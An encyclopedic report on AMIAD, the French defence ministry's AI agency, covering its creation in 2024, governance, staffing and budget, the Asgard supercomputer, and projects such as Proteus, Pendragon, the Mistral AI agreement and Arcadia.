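# AMIAD: France's defence ministry agency for military AI

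## Why France created the agency and what powers it has, 2018 to 2024

The Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD) is the French defence ministry's agency for artificial intelligence. It was created on 1 May 2024 and answers directly to the minister. The engineer Bertrand Rondepierre has been its director since then. Its staff develop AI for the armed forces, buy it from companies and advise the minister on it. The agency has its main site at Bruz, outside Rennes in Brittany, a research group on the campus of the École polytechnique, the engineering school at Palaiseau near Paris, and a branch office at Balard, in Paris.

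AMIAD works alongside the much larger Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the ministry's arms procurement directorate, which prepares weapons programmes, equips the forces and promotes arms exports. The military programming law, which sets French defence spending over several years (currently 2024 to 2030), covers funding for both. Anne Le Hénanff, a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, who examined part of the defence budget in October 2024, noted in her opinion that the report annexed to the law set out efforts on innovation, space, drones and ground-based air defence but mentioned AI only briefly. The ministry made AI a priority only later, in the yearly update of the spending plan.

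Le Hénanff attributes the change to ChatGPT, which may well explain the timing, although the policy is older than ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, the best-known kind of foundation model. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The ministry wanted to train such models itself and specialise them on its own data, including radar images and sonar tracks.

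### From the Villani report to Artemis.IA

In 2018 the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani delivered the report behind France's first national AI strategy. CEDIP's *L’Etat et l’IA* (2024), a training document for civil servants, lists the report's four priority sectors as health, transport, the environment and defence. Rondepierre, who contributed to the defence section, later said the report had mainly drawn attention to AI. He told a hearing on 29 January 2025 that when he looked for work in industry after training in AI, he heard that the subject was not a key one (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025). After 2018, he said, decision-makers in government and business recognised AI as an issue. Investment followed, notably in AI research institutes.

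*Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* traces the defence ministry's own policy to a speech that Florence Parly, then the minister, gave at Saclay on 5 April 2019, and to a task force report that September. In *Bertrand Rondepierre*, an interview published by the ministry, Rondepierre also dates the breakthrough for defence AI in France to 2019.

The ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019) served as the ministry's strategy, and its reasoning still explains much of what AMIAD does. It argued that large digital companies, mostly American and Chinese, were ahead because their customers continually supplied them with data. The armed forces could no longer expect to lead and would have to adapt civilian technology. This posed little difficulty for accounts or personnel management, where a ministry's needs resemble those of any large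 company and the market already met them. But civilian firms did not write software for infrared, radar or sonar data. Military systems also often have to work in open, unfamiliar surroundings with little power and limited bandwidth, and the ministry has to qualify them before they enter service.

The task force therefore set a working rule that the ministry would start from existing algorithms, most of them open source, and invest more in designing its own as the data or the use became more military. The report described the AI of the time as fragile in unknown environments, sometimes hard to explain and capable of gross errors, which was why most users still kept it to elementary or non-critical tasks. Its road map named seven priority fields, among them decision support, intelligence, robotics and logistics, and also included a ministerial ethics committee.

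It was less clear who would build all this. Before 2024, the defence innovation agency (Agence de l'innovation de défense) was the ministry's authority for AI. A coordination cell there ran exchanges between services and tracked their projects, according to Le Hénanff's Assemblée nationale opinion. Rondepierre told parliament that the ministry had tended to outsource for decades.

Artemis.IA shows how slowly a large project could move under those conditions. Rondepierre conceived the programme in 2015, before he left for the private sector, to let the ministry store and process data in bulk and to give it the processors to do so. At the 2025 hearing, the deputy Édouard Bénard said that the contract had gone to Thales and Atos and the announcement dated from 2022, but there were still no concrete results. He asked whether this revealed a structural weakness in French AI projects. Rondepierre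 accepted the criticism with a qualification. He said the ministry had probably had the right idea a little too early, as neither the technology nor its environment had been mature enough in 2015.

That is the designer's own verdict, and it is generous, because immaturity in 2015 does not explain why a programme announced seven years later had so little to show by 2025. Rondepierre conceded that one could question the sums and the speed, but said the effort had produced some results, citing a ministry chatbot. Le Hénanff had also found that several services had started their own AI projects, which risked duplicating Artemis.IA.

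### The strategy and the decree of 2024

When Rondepierre took up his post in February 2024, the ministry already had, by his count, about 400 use cases for AI. *L’IA enjeux de défense*, the ministry's press kit for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, gives a figure of more than 400, ranging from simple ideas to systems already in service with the forces. *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense* (2026), a ministry text republished by the French association AASSDN two years after his arrival, still gives 400. None of these documents shows how many were in use by soldiers or office staff, which is the figure needed to measure the problem.

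Rondepierre's description of the problem is consistent. In his ministère des Armées interview, he called the ministry's ability to put AI into production for weapons systems "quite limited" in recent years. In software engineering, a program in production is one that people use every day and someone maintains, as opposed to a demonstration. A slide from AMIAD's *Défense et IA* (2024), which the agency presented two months after its creation, sums up the agency's whole mission as putting AI into production.

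The new strategy began as an internal ministerial instruction on 18 January 2024. Sébastien Lecornu, by then the minister, announced it publicly on 8 March at the École polytechnique. According to a release from the ministère des Armées (2024), its main elements included the agency and a network of 15 data and AI centres across the ministry. The strategy also called for the ministry to have its own computing power, which led to the classified supercomputer Asgard. The ministry put the cost of the whole effort at about €2 billion up to 2030.

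Lecornu (2024), in *Ordre du jour de Monsieur Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées*, compared the new agency to the atomic energy commission that de Gaulle founded in 1945 and that began the French nuclear deterrent. He said AMIAD's task was to let France master AI without depending on other powers. The comparison conveys the agency's political weight but misleads about the technology, because a state can hardly hope to keep AI to itself. Rondepierre told deputies ten months later that AI, unlike nuclear technology, spreads, since anyone can run powerful algorithms on a personal computer.

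His idea of sovereignty is more modest than the minister's. He does not think it is realistic for France to produce everything. He wants the ministry to have enough people who understand existing technologies that it could do the work itself if France lost access to one. For example, he says open-source models might one day stop being openly available.

Decree no. 2024-376 of 23 April 2024 set up AMIAD as a *service à compétence nationale*, a government department with a nationwide remit. The decree gives some indication of AMIAD's rank, since under ministère des Armées guidance a service attached directly to a minister needs a decree, while a lesser legal act is enough for one attached to a department head. The guidance also cites a 2013 government circular under which neither greater visibility for a priority policy nor exemptions from staffing and procurement rules justify creating an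 agency. By that test, the case for AMIAD has to rest on the gap between use cases and working products.

Le Hénanff lists the agency's missions as follows:

- carrying out the ministry's AI policy;
- steering and running its AI projects;
- acting as its technical authority on AI;
- promoting defence AI inside and outside the ministry;
- conducting and coordinating academic research;
- setting up partnerships with public bodies and companies.

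The agency's head, Rondepierre, graduated from the École polytechnique, Télécom Paris and the master's programme in machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay. He began his career at the DGA and then worked with Villani on the national strategy. According to the ministry text republished by AASSDN, he later held management posts at Google Research and Google Brain, ran research projects in generative AI and took part in Google Brain's merger with DeepMind. He was working for Google DeepMind when the ministry recruited him.

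### Who decides

The ministry set the agency's internal rules four months after the agency opened, in the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle pour l’intelligence* (2024). Rondepierre signed the instruction, which is dated 4 September.

An executive committee chaired by the minister sets AMIAD's strategy. Its permanent members are the chief of the defence staff, the head of the DGA, the secretary general for administration and the director general for digital affairs. Rondepierre reports to the minister in this committee but is not a permanent member. The ministry's inspectorate, the Contrôle général des armées, is notified of meetings and may send a representative. The committee is therefore made up mostly of people whose organisations use AMIAD's work or operate alongside it, and the minister settles disputes.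 Within AMIAD, a management board turns the strategy into objectives, and each member is responsible for those assigned to them.

The director is the ministry's technical authority for defence AI, which in practice means he issues formal expert opinions drafted by his technical department. He can sign defence contracts, chairs the commissions that review them and is responsible for the agency's budget line. Signing contracts himself is faster than asking the DGA to buy on his behalf each time. However, AMIAD still relies on the DGA to handle some purchases, act as its staff's employer and provide support services at Bruz.

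The instruction also allows AMIAD's technical teams to label defence AI products and, where appropriate, to certify them. This could become one of the agency's strongest powers, since companies and services might want its label. For now the power is weak on paper, because the instruction sets no criteria for a label and does not require one before a system is fielded. The cell that checks whether the agency's own products conform also sets the method for assessing products made by others. It reports to the deputy director for projects, who is also responsible for deadlines and delivery. AMIAD has reason to separate these roles further, because it builds, buys and certifies products.

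AMIAD has more influence than authority over the rest of the ministry. One of its deputy directors convenes the services every quarter, maps their AI projects and works to keep them coherent, but nothing in the instruction lets AMIAD stop a project it opposes. According to Le Hénanff's Assemblée nationale opinion, this is deliberate, and the agency should coordinate initiatives and serve as a technical reference without dictating to anyone. But she feared that AMIAD would become one more office to consult, so she recommended giving it strong powers to steer policy and dividing responsibilities more clearly between it, the innovation agency, the DGA and the ministry's several digital departments.

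Rondepierre's evidence three months later partly supports her account. He told deputies that the ministry had chosen not to transfer all the AI money to AMIAD and that many programmes, including the planned autonomous combat drone, remained with the DGA. He described his dealings with the services as a balancing act that was working for the moment. The ministry was already planning another reorganisation, which would group its digital bodies in a new commissariat. Rondepierre expected AMIAD to join it after the agency's build-up, and said talks on convergence could begin from the end of 2026. He expected to keep his direct line to the minister.

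### Three ways of working, three kinds of use

Rondepierre told parliament that AMIAD builds systems itself (*faire*), has them built (*faire faire*) and builds them with others (*faire avec*).

The new part of the policy is that the ministry builds AI itself. He calls this "re-arsenalisation", referring to the time when the state made weapons in its own arsenals. He argues that a ministry without people who can write AI cannot judge what it is buying, and that some work should never be done outside the state, the most extreme example being AI for the nuclear deterrent.

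Asked about Mistral AI, the French developer of language models, Rondepierre said he has no reason to have his own teams build a product if a company can supply it at the right level, at the right price and in time.

Building with a partner (*faire avec*) suits work that depends on the ministry's confidential data. Theatrum Belli's *Collaboration entre Dassault Aviation et l’Agence ministérielle pour l’IA de défense (AMIAD)* presents the agency's agreement with Dassault Aviation, the maker of the Rafale fighter, as a demonstration of this approach in air combat.

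AMIAD classifies uses of AI by how close they are to combat. Administrative AI (*IA organique*) covers the work of running the ministry as an organisation, such as managing staff, finances and buildings. An example is GenIAl.intradef, a platform of generative AI services for ministry staff. A ministère des Armées release credits its development to the data and AI centre of the administration secretariat, and names AMIAD among several bodies that helped put it into service. If this is the chatbot that Rondepierre told deputies "we" had delivered in 2024, much of the credit belongs to other bodies. The ministry built this tool itself, although the 2019 task force had thought the market could meet needs in this field.

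AI for planning and intelligence is called *IA en temps réfléchi*, roughly "AI with time to think". It helps staff officers and analysts interpret information from the field, including on logistics. Rondepierre gives the example of a drone sending back pictures of terrain, which software can sift faster and more completely than a human operator. The aim is to shorten the time between observing something and deciding how to respond.

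Embedded AI runs in real time inside missiles, aircraft and other equipment. At an exercise on the Larzac plateau, the army showed a counter-drone gun that helps its operator aim, a product of AMIAD's work with the army's technical section. Rondepierre reported that the chiefs of staff seemed rather pleased with it. The agency depends on others most for embedded AI. Rondepierre told the deputies that to put an algorithm into a submarine or an aircraft, the state has to bring new AI companies together with the large contractors who hold the complex systems, and the ministry has to learn to specify and buy different things from before.

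## Staff, budget and the Asgard supercomputer, 2024 to 2026

### Recruitment and the Bruz site

AMIAD started with about fifty experts from existing ministry teams, who joined from September 2024. That October, the ministère des Armées announced that the agency's hundredth engineer would arrive within days, ahead of schedule. AMIAD had 105 staff on 1 January 2025, and Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale hearing later that month that it should soon have 115.

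AMIAD had 105 staff in January 2025 and aimed to reach 300 by the end of 2026, which required about eight net arrivals a month. It had hired fifty to sixty experts in its first eight months, so it had to recruit somewhat faster while replacing anyone who left. The ministry's later texts repeat the target without a headcount, so 105 is the last firm figure. In its portrait of the agency, which AASSDN republished in March 2026, the ministry still aimed to recruit 300 people by the end of that year. In a job advertisement online in July 2026, *Ingénieur en développement embarqué expert F/H*, it expected more than 300 staff "d'ici 2027" (by 2027), which could mean the same deadline or a later one.

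Three quarters of the posts are technical. Rondepierre wants military personnel to make up 10% of the total, or about thirty people by the end of 2026. They come from operational units rather than computing and stay for two or three years. He hopes they will make the agency's work more military, then take knowledge of AI into the senior posts they later hold. Rondepierre gave no number when Bénard asked about progress.

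AMIAD has to recruit most of its AI specialists from outside the state, because the civil service has few of them. Ordinary civil service pay scales made this difficult, but the government's interministerial digital directorate, Dinum, has since published reference pay scales for digital jobs, which give AMIAD more flexibility. For example, the ministère des Armées' *Ingénieur IA F/H*, an advertisement for an AI engineer at Bruz, offers a permanent contract on the Dinum scale, with some remote working, to someone with a master's-level degree and five to ten years' experience.

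Rondepierre says matching private salaries is neither possible nor desirable, but that pay no longer stops people from joining. AMIAD also offers work that recruits could not do elsewhere, and some of its experts went to sea on the navy ship *Forbin* in 2024. He told deputies that the number of applicants had astonished him because the agency had hardly advertised. He had also noticed engineers returning to Europe from large technology companies, probably because of the political situation.

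Rondepierre expects many of his recruits to move on to AI companies, and says he planned for this from the start. The turnover may be good for French industry, but it is awkward for AMIAD, which exists to bring expertise back inside the ministry and will have to keep rebuilding it. He gave the deputies no figures for departures or unfilled posts, so the only support for his claim about pay is his own statement.

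AMIAD's management and technical teams work at Bruz, on the site of DGA Maîtrise de l'information, the procurement directorate's centre for information systems. According to the programme in the ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants*, engineers at the centre work on cyber defence, measure how well missile seekers perform and run a reference centre for electronic warfare, so AMIAD's developers work near people who know military data. Vautrin, by then the minister, opened a new building for the agency there on 19 June 2026.

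### Research at Palaiseau

AMIAD's smaller site, a research centre on the École polytechnique campus, does longer-term work. Lecornu opened it on 4 March 2025. According to the ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), the centre aims to develop defence AI with civilian and academic researchers, draw young people into the field and raise the ministry's profile through leading international publications. Rondepierre told deputies that AMIAD had hired doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The agency works with existing bodies such as the atomic energy commission (CEA), the computing institute Inria and the national research centre CNRS instead of duplicating them.

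The second and third aims depend on each other, because a young researcher's career depends largely on publications. But the ministry's most distinctive asset is data it cannot release, so the centre will presumably have to publish methods tested on open data and leave colleagues at Bruz to try them on the ministry's data.

At the opening, Lecornu also announced €15 million for a school-wide defence institute at the École polytechnique. The school's director general, Laura Chaubard, said the institute would bring engineers and scientists together on AI, cyber security and quantum technologies.

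AMIAD and the engineering school ENSTA created a joint robotics laboratory, LARIAD, through an agreement of 18 February 2026. AMIAD and ENSTA's computer science and systems engineering unit will share technology and resources for research on robots and drones, according to Theatrum Belli's *Ministère des Armées : Création d'un laboratoire dédié à l'IA*. AMIAD works on a similar subject in Pendragon, its project for an army unit of robots and drones. The announcement included no budget, staff numbers or expected results.

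### How much money AMIAD controls

In March 2024 Lecornu told *Les Echos* that AMIAD would receive around €300 million a year. Research Professional News pointed out that this would use up all the money the government had promised for defence AI between 2024 and 2030. Seven years at €300 million would total €2.1 billion, close to the €2 billion promised. A year later ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* still put the agency's budget at €300 million.

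Rondepierre's evidence to parliament is hard to reconcile with that. He put the minister's announced total at €1.8 billion, or about €257 million a year over seven years. He received part of this money through an "AI patch" in the programming law, while many programmes stayed with the DGA, but he did not say how large his part was. The €300 million is therefore probably a rough yearly figure for defence AI across the ministry, of which AMIAD controls an unstated part. The ministry's 2026 portrait of the agency gives its staff target and two sites but no budget for 2026 or 2027.

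Total French spending on defence AI is hard to establish because it depends on how much of programmes such as the DGA's planned autonomous combat drone is counted. Frank Giletti, a Rassemblement national deputy, told the hearing that the 2025 budget bill contained €700 million in commitment authorisations for the drone. Such authorisations cap the value of the contracts a ministry may sign, and the payments can follow over several years. Giletti asked what share would go to AI, and Rondepierre gave no figure.

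Several deputies compared the French sums with American and Chinese investment and asked whether they were enough. Rondepierre said that he had enough money and staff for his mission, and that he would consider a good part of the job done if 300 experts could deliver in 2026 what the private sector delivers. His answer is weak evidence that the funding is sufficient, because a director who answers to the minister is unlikely to tell parliament that the minister has underfunded him. He was more forthcoming about computing, saying that more machines let a team test ideas faster and that the ministry needed to plan for replacing the ones it bought.

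### Asgard

He meant Asgard, the ministry's classified supercomputer for AI. In March 2024 Lecornu had promised the agency's engineers that it would enter service in 2025. The name abbreviates a French phrase meaning roughly "sovereign architecture for generating artificial intelligence for research and defence". In October 2024 the ministry announced that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the American computer maker, and Orange, the French telecoms company, had won the contract. It planned delivery for autumn 2025 and full operation by the end of that year. The project moved faster than Artemis.IA. Asgard opened on 4 September 2025 at Mont-Valérien, a military site in Suresnes, just west of Paris, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025).

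A computer of this type links many GPUs, the processors used to train large AI models, so that they can share a single task. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* describes a dense cluster with fast connections and storage that can supply it with long recordings from many sensors, but that description would fit almost any large AI machine. Neither this account nor the ministry's contract announcement gives the number or model of GPUs, so the claim that Asgard is Europe's most powerful classified AI supercomputer comes without supporting figures. The claim would be difficult to test even with those figures, because it compares Asgard only with other classified machines.

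Asgard has no internet connection, and French citizens with clearance for defence secrets maintain it. In his ministère des Armées interview, Rondepierre said it would give the ministry a large capacity at "secret" level, which it had lacked. Both the armed forces and defence companies can use the machine. Engineers can train models on recordings from operations and exercises, which they cannot put on a commercial cloud service. Army Recognition's analyst Evan Lerouvillois suggests that likely uses include recognising targets in infrared and radar images, detecting drones by their sound and radio signals, and simulating rough terrain for ground robots.

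Military AI needs usable data as well as computing power. Rondepierre told deputies that the state still handles defence secrets much as it once handled paper documents in safes. Intelligence, tactical data on equipment and logistics records sit in separate systems with different classifications, but useful AI often needs them together. Combining them conflicts with security rules and the design of the ministry's information systems. He said his main challenge for 2025 was finding technical ways around this, and he expected questions of practice, risk and perhaps regulation to follow.

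Rondepierre also told the deputies that retraining a foundation model, such as a large language model, for defence in a more or less reasonable time would require the whole of "the current computer". He was speaking seven months before Asgard opened, so he may have meant the machine on order or an older one. He did not specify the size of the model or how long the retraining would take.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (the fragments of words in its training text). A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training takes about six months on 1,000 GPUs and a year on 500. These figures are illustrative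 and not Asgard's own, but they show why someone who needs a model quickly would want to use every available GPU.

Adapting an existing model takes far less computing time. With a billion tokens of new text, the same thousand GPUs would finish one pass in under twenty minutes, although engineers usually run such jobs many times. AMIAD can therefore specialise other people's models every day, but training its own from scratch would make the forces and companies that share the machine wait. Lerouvillois expects Asgard to let several teams experiment in parallel and send updates to units more often, which is plausible as long as nobody is training a very large model.

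### Dependence on American hardware

Asgard has "sovereign" in its name, but its manufacturer and its GPU supplier, Nvidia, are both American. Orange manages the software layer, and France fully controls the machine's operation. *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, treats Asgard as the clearest example of the limits on French independence.

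Rondepierre told deputies that Nvidia has a near-monopoly on GPUs, which forces the ministry to buy them through its partners. He said the problem went far beyond his agency and that the economy ministry and the president's office were discussing it at the highest level. If a French or European company offered an alternative, AMIAD would have to work out how to use it, because software and hardware are so closely linked. Developers write much of their AI software with Nvidia's programming tools, and moving that software to another chip can mean rewriting and retesting it.

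A French manufacturer could have built Asgard, but probably not with competitive European GPUs. Eviden, a subsidiary of the French group Atos, built the extension of France's Jean Zay research supercomputer (CNRS, *Jean Zay supercomputer*), but that machine also runs on Nvidia GPUs. Eviden won the competition for the new European supercomputer Alice Recoque in November 2025, as the CEA announced. Alice Recoque will include a processor from the European designer SiPearl, but its GPUs will come from AMD, another American company.

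A supplier's refusal to cooperate would matter most when France needed spare parts or a new machine. Once the chips are running in an isolated machine that French staff maintain, the manufacturer has no network connection through which to switch them off or collect data. In his interview for the ministry, Rondepierre said that Asgard would guarantee French sovereignty in the long term, but he told deputies that the machine would be obsolete within a few years. Both can be true only if France can keep buying replacements. Army Recognition fairly calls a large computer at home a hedge against the volatile price and supply of advanced chips, though it offers that protection only while the machine lasts.

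RSIS reports that the ministry's answer is to apply strict data security when it works with foreign companies while Europe builds the capacity to make its own advanced hardware. When it announced the Asgard contract, the ministry also promised an industrial plan for defence supercomputers, led by the DGA. The other participants are the CEA's military applications directorate, the foreign intelligence service, AMIAD and the joint directorate that runs the forces' networks (Dirisi). The plan might include research on future computer architectures, a joint research chair or support for innovation. These measures are modest against a near-monopoly and would at best help the generation of machines after next.

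By June 2026 the ministry was describing its aim more carefully. It wanted to be sovereign in designing and operating its AI systems and to control the dependencies it accepts, according to its statement in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle : L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). Asgard meets that standard for operation, since France can run it without a foreign supplier's consent, but France still needs a foreign supplier to build its successor.

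### The digital commissariat

AMIAD would rather not look after infrastructure of this kind. This is one reason Rondepierre supports the new digital commissariat, which Lecornu announced in his January 2025 address to the forces. Le Hénanff told the hearing that, as she understood it, the commissariat would include the defence digital agency (then part of the DGA), the ministry's digital policy directorate, Dirisi and AMIAD. She welcomed the attempt to simplify but thought that, at first sight, it might complicate matters further, and asked how much autonomy AMIAD would keep.

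Rondepierre replied that he was spending much of his time on the reform. He wanted a single operator to supply the supercomputer, hosting, software and modern cloud services. At the time he had to deal with hosting himself, which took effort away from deploying applications. He expected AMIAD to hand over some of this general digital work and take on a particular role in data.

The ministry had decided on the move, but his timetable left it able to reconsider, since the talks that could begin at the end of 2026 were about a "possible convergence". The ministry's 2026 texts on the agency do not mention the move. In the portrait that AASSDN republished in March, AMIAD is still directly attached to the minister. In June the ministry put the agency in charge of applying its new, faster purchasing rules for defence AI. The merger therefore remains a decision in principle with no announced date.

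## What the agency builds and buys, 2025 to 2026

### The chatbot and the anti-drone gun

AMIAD's first two deliveries were part of an office chatbot and an aiming aid for an anti-drone gun. In both cases the agency supplied AI for a product that other parts of the ministry had started.

The chatbot belongs to GenIAl.intradef, a platform that the administration secretariat's data and AI centre had been developing since 2022. AMIAD produced its first language model adapted to the ministry's vocabulary, according to *GenIAl.intradef* (2025), an entry in the Bibliothèque des initiatives, a French civil service catalogue of projects. So Rondepierre had some grounds for telling deputies that "we" had delivered a chatbot. Staff gained access gradually from December 2024. The platform answers questions, summarises and translates documents, transcribes recordings and extracts text from images. The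 ministère des Armées also lists Artemis.IA among the investments behind the platform.

By April 2026 RSIS put the number of users at more than 100,000. That is a wide reach for software less than eighteen months old, but the figure does not measure how often people return to it or how much time they save. The general staff wants the software to free up time for the parts of staff work that need the most thought.

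Proteus is an anti-drone gun. General Pierre Schill, the army's chief of staff, told the Senate that army workshops had taken old 20 mm guns and added an optical sight, a weather station and a computer with AI software made with AMIAD, according to Defense Magazine's *French Army is to receive 50 PROTEUS anti-drone systems*. The AI helps the gunner aim at where the drone will be when the shell arrives. A shell takes roughly a second to travel 800 metres, during which a drone flying at 70 km/h moves about 20 metres, and small drones change direction often.

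The army's technical section developed Proteus within months, and the DGA then ordered kits for an improved version, Standard 2. The kits contain day and infrared sensors, a processor suited to AI and a better display, and their software predicts the drone's path. Army Recognition's *French Army set to deploy 50 PROTEUS anti-drone systems* gives a target of 50 systems by the end of 2026. The 35th Parachute Artillery Regiment, the first unit to receive the gun, fired it at Canjuers in southern France on 18 October 2025. Army Recognition's *French paratroopers test PROTEUS 20mm counter-drone system amid UAS swarm threats* identifies the regiment's guns as Standard 1, so those firings are poor evidence of how well the newer aiming aid works.

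Proteus is still the clearest example of AMIAD doing what the ministry created it to do. The army had a need and a working gun, AMIAD's engineers added software, and the DGA paid for production. The project was small and used equipment the army already owned.

### Mistral AI

For language models, AMIAD mostly relies on Mistral AI. At the January 2025 Assemblée nationale hearing, Rondepierre said the agency chose the company for its French roots and international reputation. He thought both sides would gain. Mistral could tell other customers that the armed forces trusted its products, and it would work on problems few of those customers have, such as analysing satellite images and hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light and can help distinguish materials. He did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because that would divert it from its main business.

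A memorandum followed in March 2025. The ministère des Armées said it covered research on robotics, automation, models small enough to run inside equipment, and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. It also covered turning some of the results into products for the forces. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (April 2026) listed the same research themes and also mentioned products, but neither source named any.

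The larger commitment is the ministry's three-year framework agreement with Mistral, overseen by AMIAD and notified to the company on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making*. Notification brings a French public contract into force. A framework agreement usually sets the terms for later orders, so the signature alone does not show how much the ministry will buy.

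The agreement covers foundation models, AI assistants and tools for processing documents. The armed services can use it, as can several public bodies, including the CEA, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographers. Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026) reports that the models can run on the customer's premises. This matters more for secrecy than the supplier's nationality, because a model on a ministry machine can answer questions without sending any data to Mistral.

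Engineers can adapt such a model to defence work in two main ways. They can continue its training on defence documents, which changes its parameters and teaches it the ministry's vocabulary and formats. Or they can leave the model as it is and connect it to a search tool, which finds relevant passages in the ministry's files and adds them to each question. A model trained on secret documents can reproduce passages from them, so the ministry would have to restrict it to people cleared for everything in its training data. A search tool can check each user's clearance before it opens a file, which makes it better suited to an organisation that keeps its secrets in separate compartments.

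*« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's technical deputy director, Alain Droniou, lists three uses for the partnership: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and steering the Pendragon robot unit. The first two suit a language model well because an official or officer can read and correct a draft. "Steering" robots is more ambiguous, but it probably means turning a commander's order into tasks for the machines, since a large language model is slow and unreliable at controlling a drone's moment-to-moment movements.

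### Pendragon and the fitting of AI into existing systems

Pendragon, AMIAD's planned robot unit for the army, has a target date of 2027. AI is meant to coordinate the machines as a group, so that each one does not need its own driver. Such software generally has to divide a mission into tasks, assign each task to a suitable machine, combine what the machines observe and reassign tasks when the unit loses a machine.

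Rondepierre told deputies that jamming in Ukraine was almost permanent and that all airborne systems would therefore need some autonomy. A robot unit that depended on a distant server would stop working when the enemy jammed the link, so each machine has to carry enough software to continue alone for a while. This would explain why AMIAD's research with Mistral includes both robotics and models that run on the equipment itself.

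RSIS presents Pendragon as an example of AI already having a tangible effect on the French forces, but it cites only the project's aim, which is not evidence of an effect. In October 2026 Thierry still listed Pendragon among the projects in progress. That is compatible with the 2027 target but gives little indication of whether the project will meet it. Demonstrating a few robots on a training ground would also be much easier than fielding a unit that soldiers could repair, supply and take into combat.

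The agreement with Dassault Aviation and a contract with Airbus concern systems that already exist. The Airbus contract is worth up to €50 million and starts with Spationav, which the navy uses to monitor shipping off the French coast. The work with Dassault is on air combat, where Rondepierre was interested in reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error and is rewarded for good results. Under the plan he described, the air force would first give AMIAD access to its simulators, so that algorithms could practise flying an aircraft and operating its weapons. The agency would consider how to put the algorithms in a real aircraft only after that.

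Rondepierre gave deputies no date for the second step. He had asked French companies with demonstrators whether they could fly them soon, but established practices were an obstacle, and he considered some of them legitimate. The caution is reasonable because software trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and behaviour that relies on those errors fails in real flight.

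### Arcadia

France's biggest military AI project is Arcadia, command software that the forces want as an alternative to the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System. AMIAD does not appear to lead the project.

Software of this type combines reports from satellites, radars, drones and soldiers into one picture of the battlefield, and helps staff officers identify targets and plan operations. NATO bought its version of Maven in 2025. In April 2026, General Benoît Desmeulles, who commands the French 1st Army Corps, described the French project as a sovereign equivalent of Maven. According to *France readies AI-powered combat data management similar to US Maven* (Ruitenberg, 2026), he expected it to be available for exercises in September 2027.

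In June General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, explained how the French design differs. Command posts would connect to one another and to servers in the field, with no distant central cloud. If the enemy destroyed one post or cut its connection, the others would keep working with the data they held. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) also reports that the army already has a network of data hubs and is buying more. The drawback of the design is that two command posts that lose contact will soon have different pictures of the battle, which the software has to reconcile when the link returns.

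Arcadia, intended as a sovereign Maven, combines several programmes, General Olivier Coquet, head of the army's technical section, said at a briefing. One, modelled on Ukraine's Delta system, is a "kill web" that links any sensor to any suitable weapon so that forces can fire sooner. The army will build it first around Atlas, the artillery system that Thales supplies (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France prepares Ukraine-inspired ‘kill web’ for battlefield awareness*). At the same briefing, General Philippe de Montenon, commander of French land forces, said Arcadia's purpose was to let allied command systems work together.

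The army tried Arcadia at Dacian Fall in Romania in 2025 and at Orion 26 in France, then took it to a NATO exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026. The Polish exercise tests whether allied systems can exchange data. A command system needs to do this, but the test does not show that officers make better decisions with it. Justel said that Maven had not integrated NATO's standards for connecting national systems, while Arcadia was designed to meet them. Palantir answered that Maven complied with the principles of those standards and that it was working towards certification. An American colonel at NATO's military headquarters said Maven already worked with more than ten NATO systems. The difference may therefore disappear before Arcadia enters service.

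The final version of the software will not be ready before the end of 2027, according to *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026), written after officials presented the software to the press on 29 September 2026. Desmeulles's date could still be right, since the forces could use a trial version in exercises before then.

#### Who runs it

Justel credited the work to the army, the general staff and the Defence Digital Commission (apparently the new digital commissariat), and did not mention AMIAD. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) likewise describes Arcadia as the general staff's platform. The army also has its own language model, Berthier, named after Napoleon's chief of staff. Berthier summarises information, retrieves operational data and helps officers draft possible courses of action.

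AMIAD has a part in Arcadia. Droniou discussed the programme in his interview with Thierry, and Mistral, whose framework agreement AMIAD steers, is one of the companies working on the software. The agency most likely provides models and technical advice, while the general staff decides what the system must do. The DGA's role is less clear. It launched Artemis.IA, on which Arcadia builds, and it normally runs purchases of this size. If it runs this one too, France's main AI programme will be another that the ministry left outside its AI agency, like the autonomous combat drone.

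#### Suppliers and European money

Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus have worked on Arcadia. Justel said the forces no longer wanted to hand a system to one manufacturer that then closed it to other companies and owned the data. Justel added that any company should be able to connect its products and everyone should be able to share the data.

Thales built its own contender in five months and intends to bid for every layer of the programme, which La Lettre values at several billion euros. Its rivals include France's ChapsVision and Denmark's Systematic. If Thales won every layer, the forces would have to enforce their open design on a supplier with little interest in it. An open design protects the ministry only if the ministry owns the connections between the layers and has engineers who can test whether a competitor's product fits. As the ministry's technical authority on AI, AMIAD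 could do that job well.

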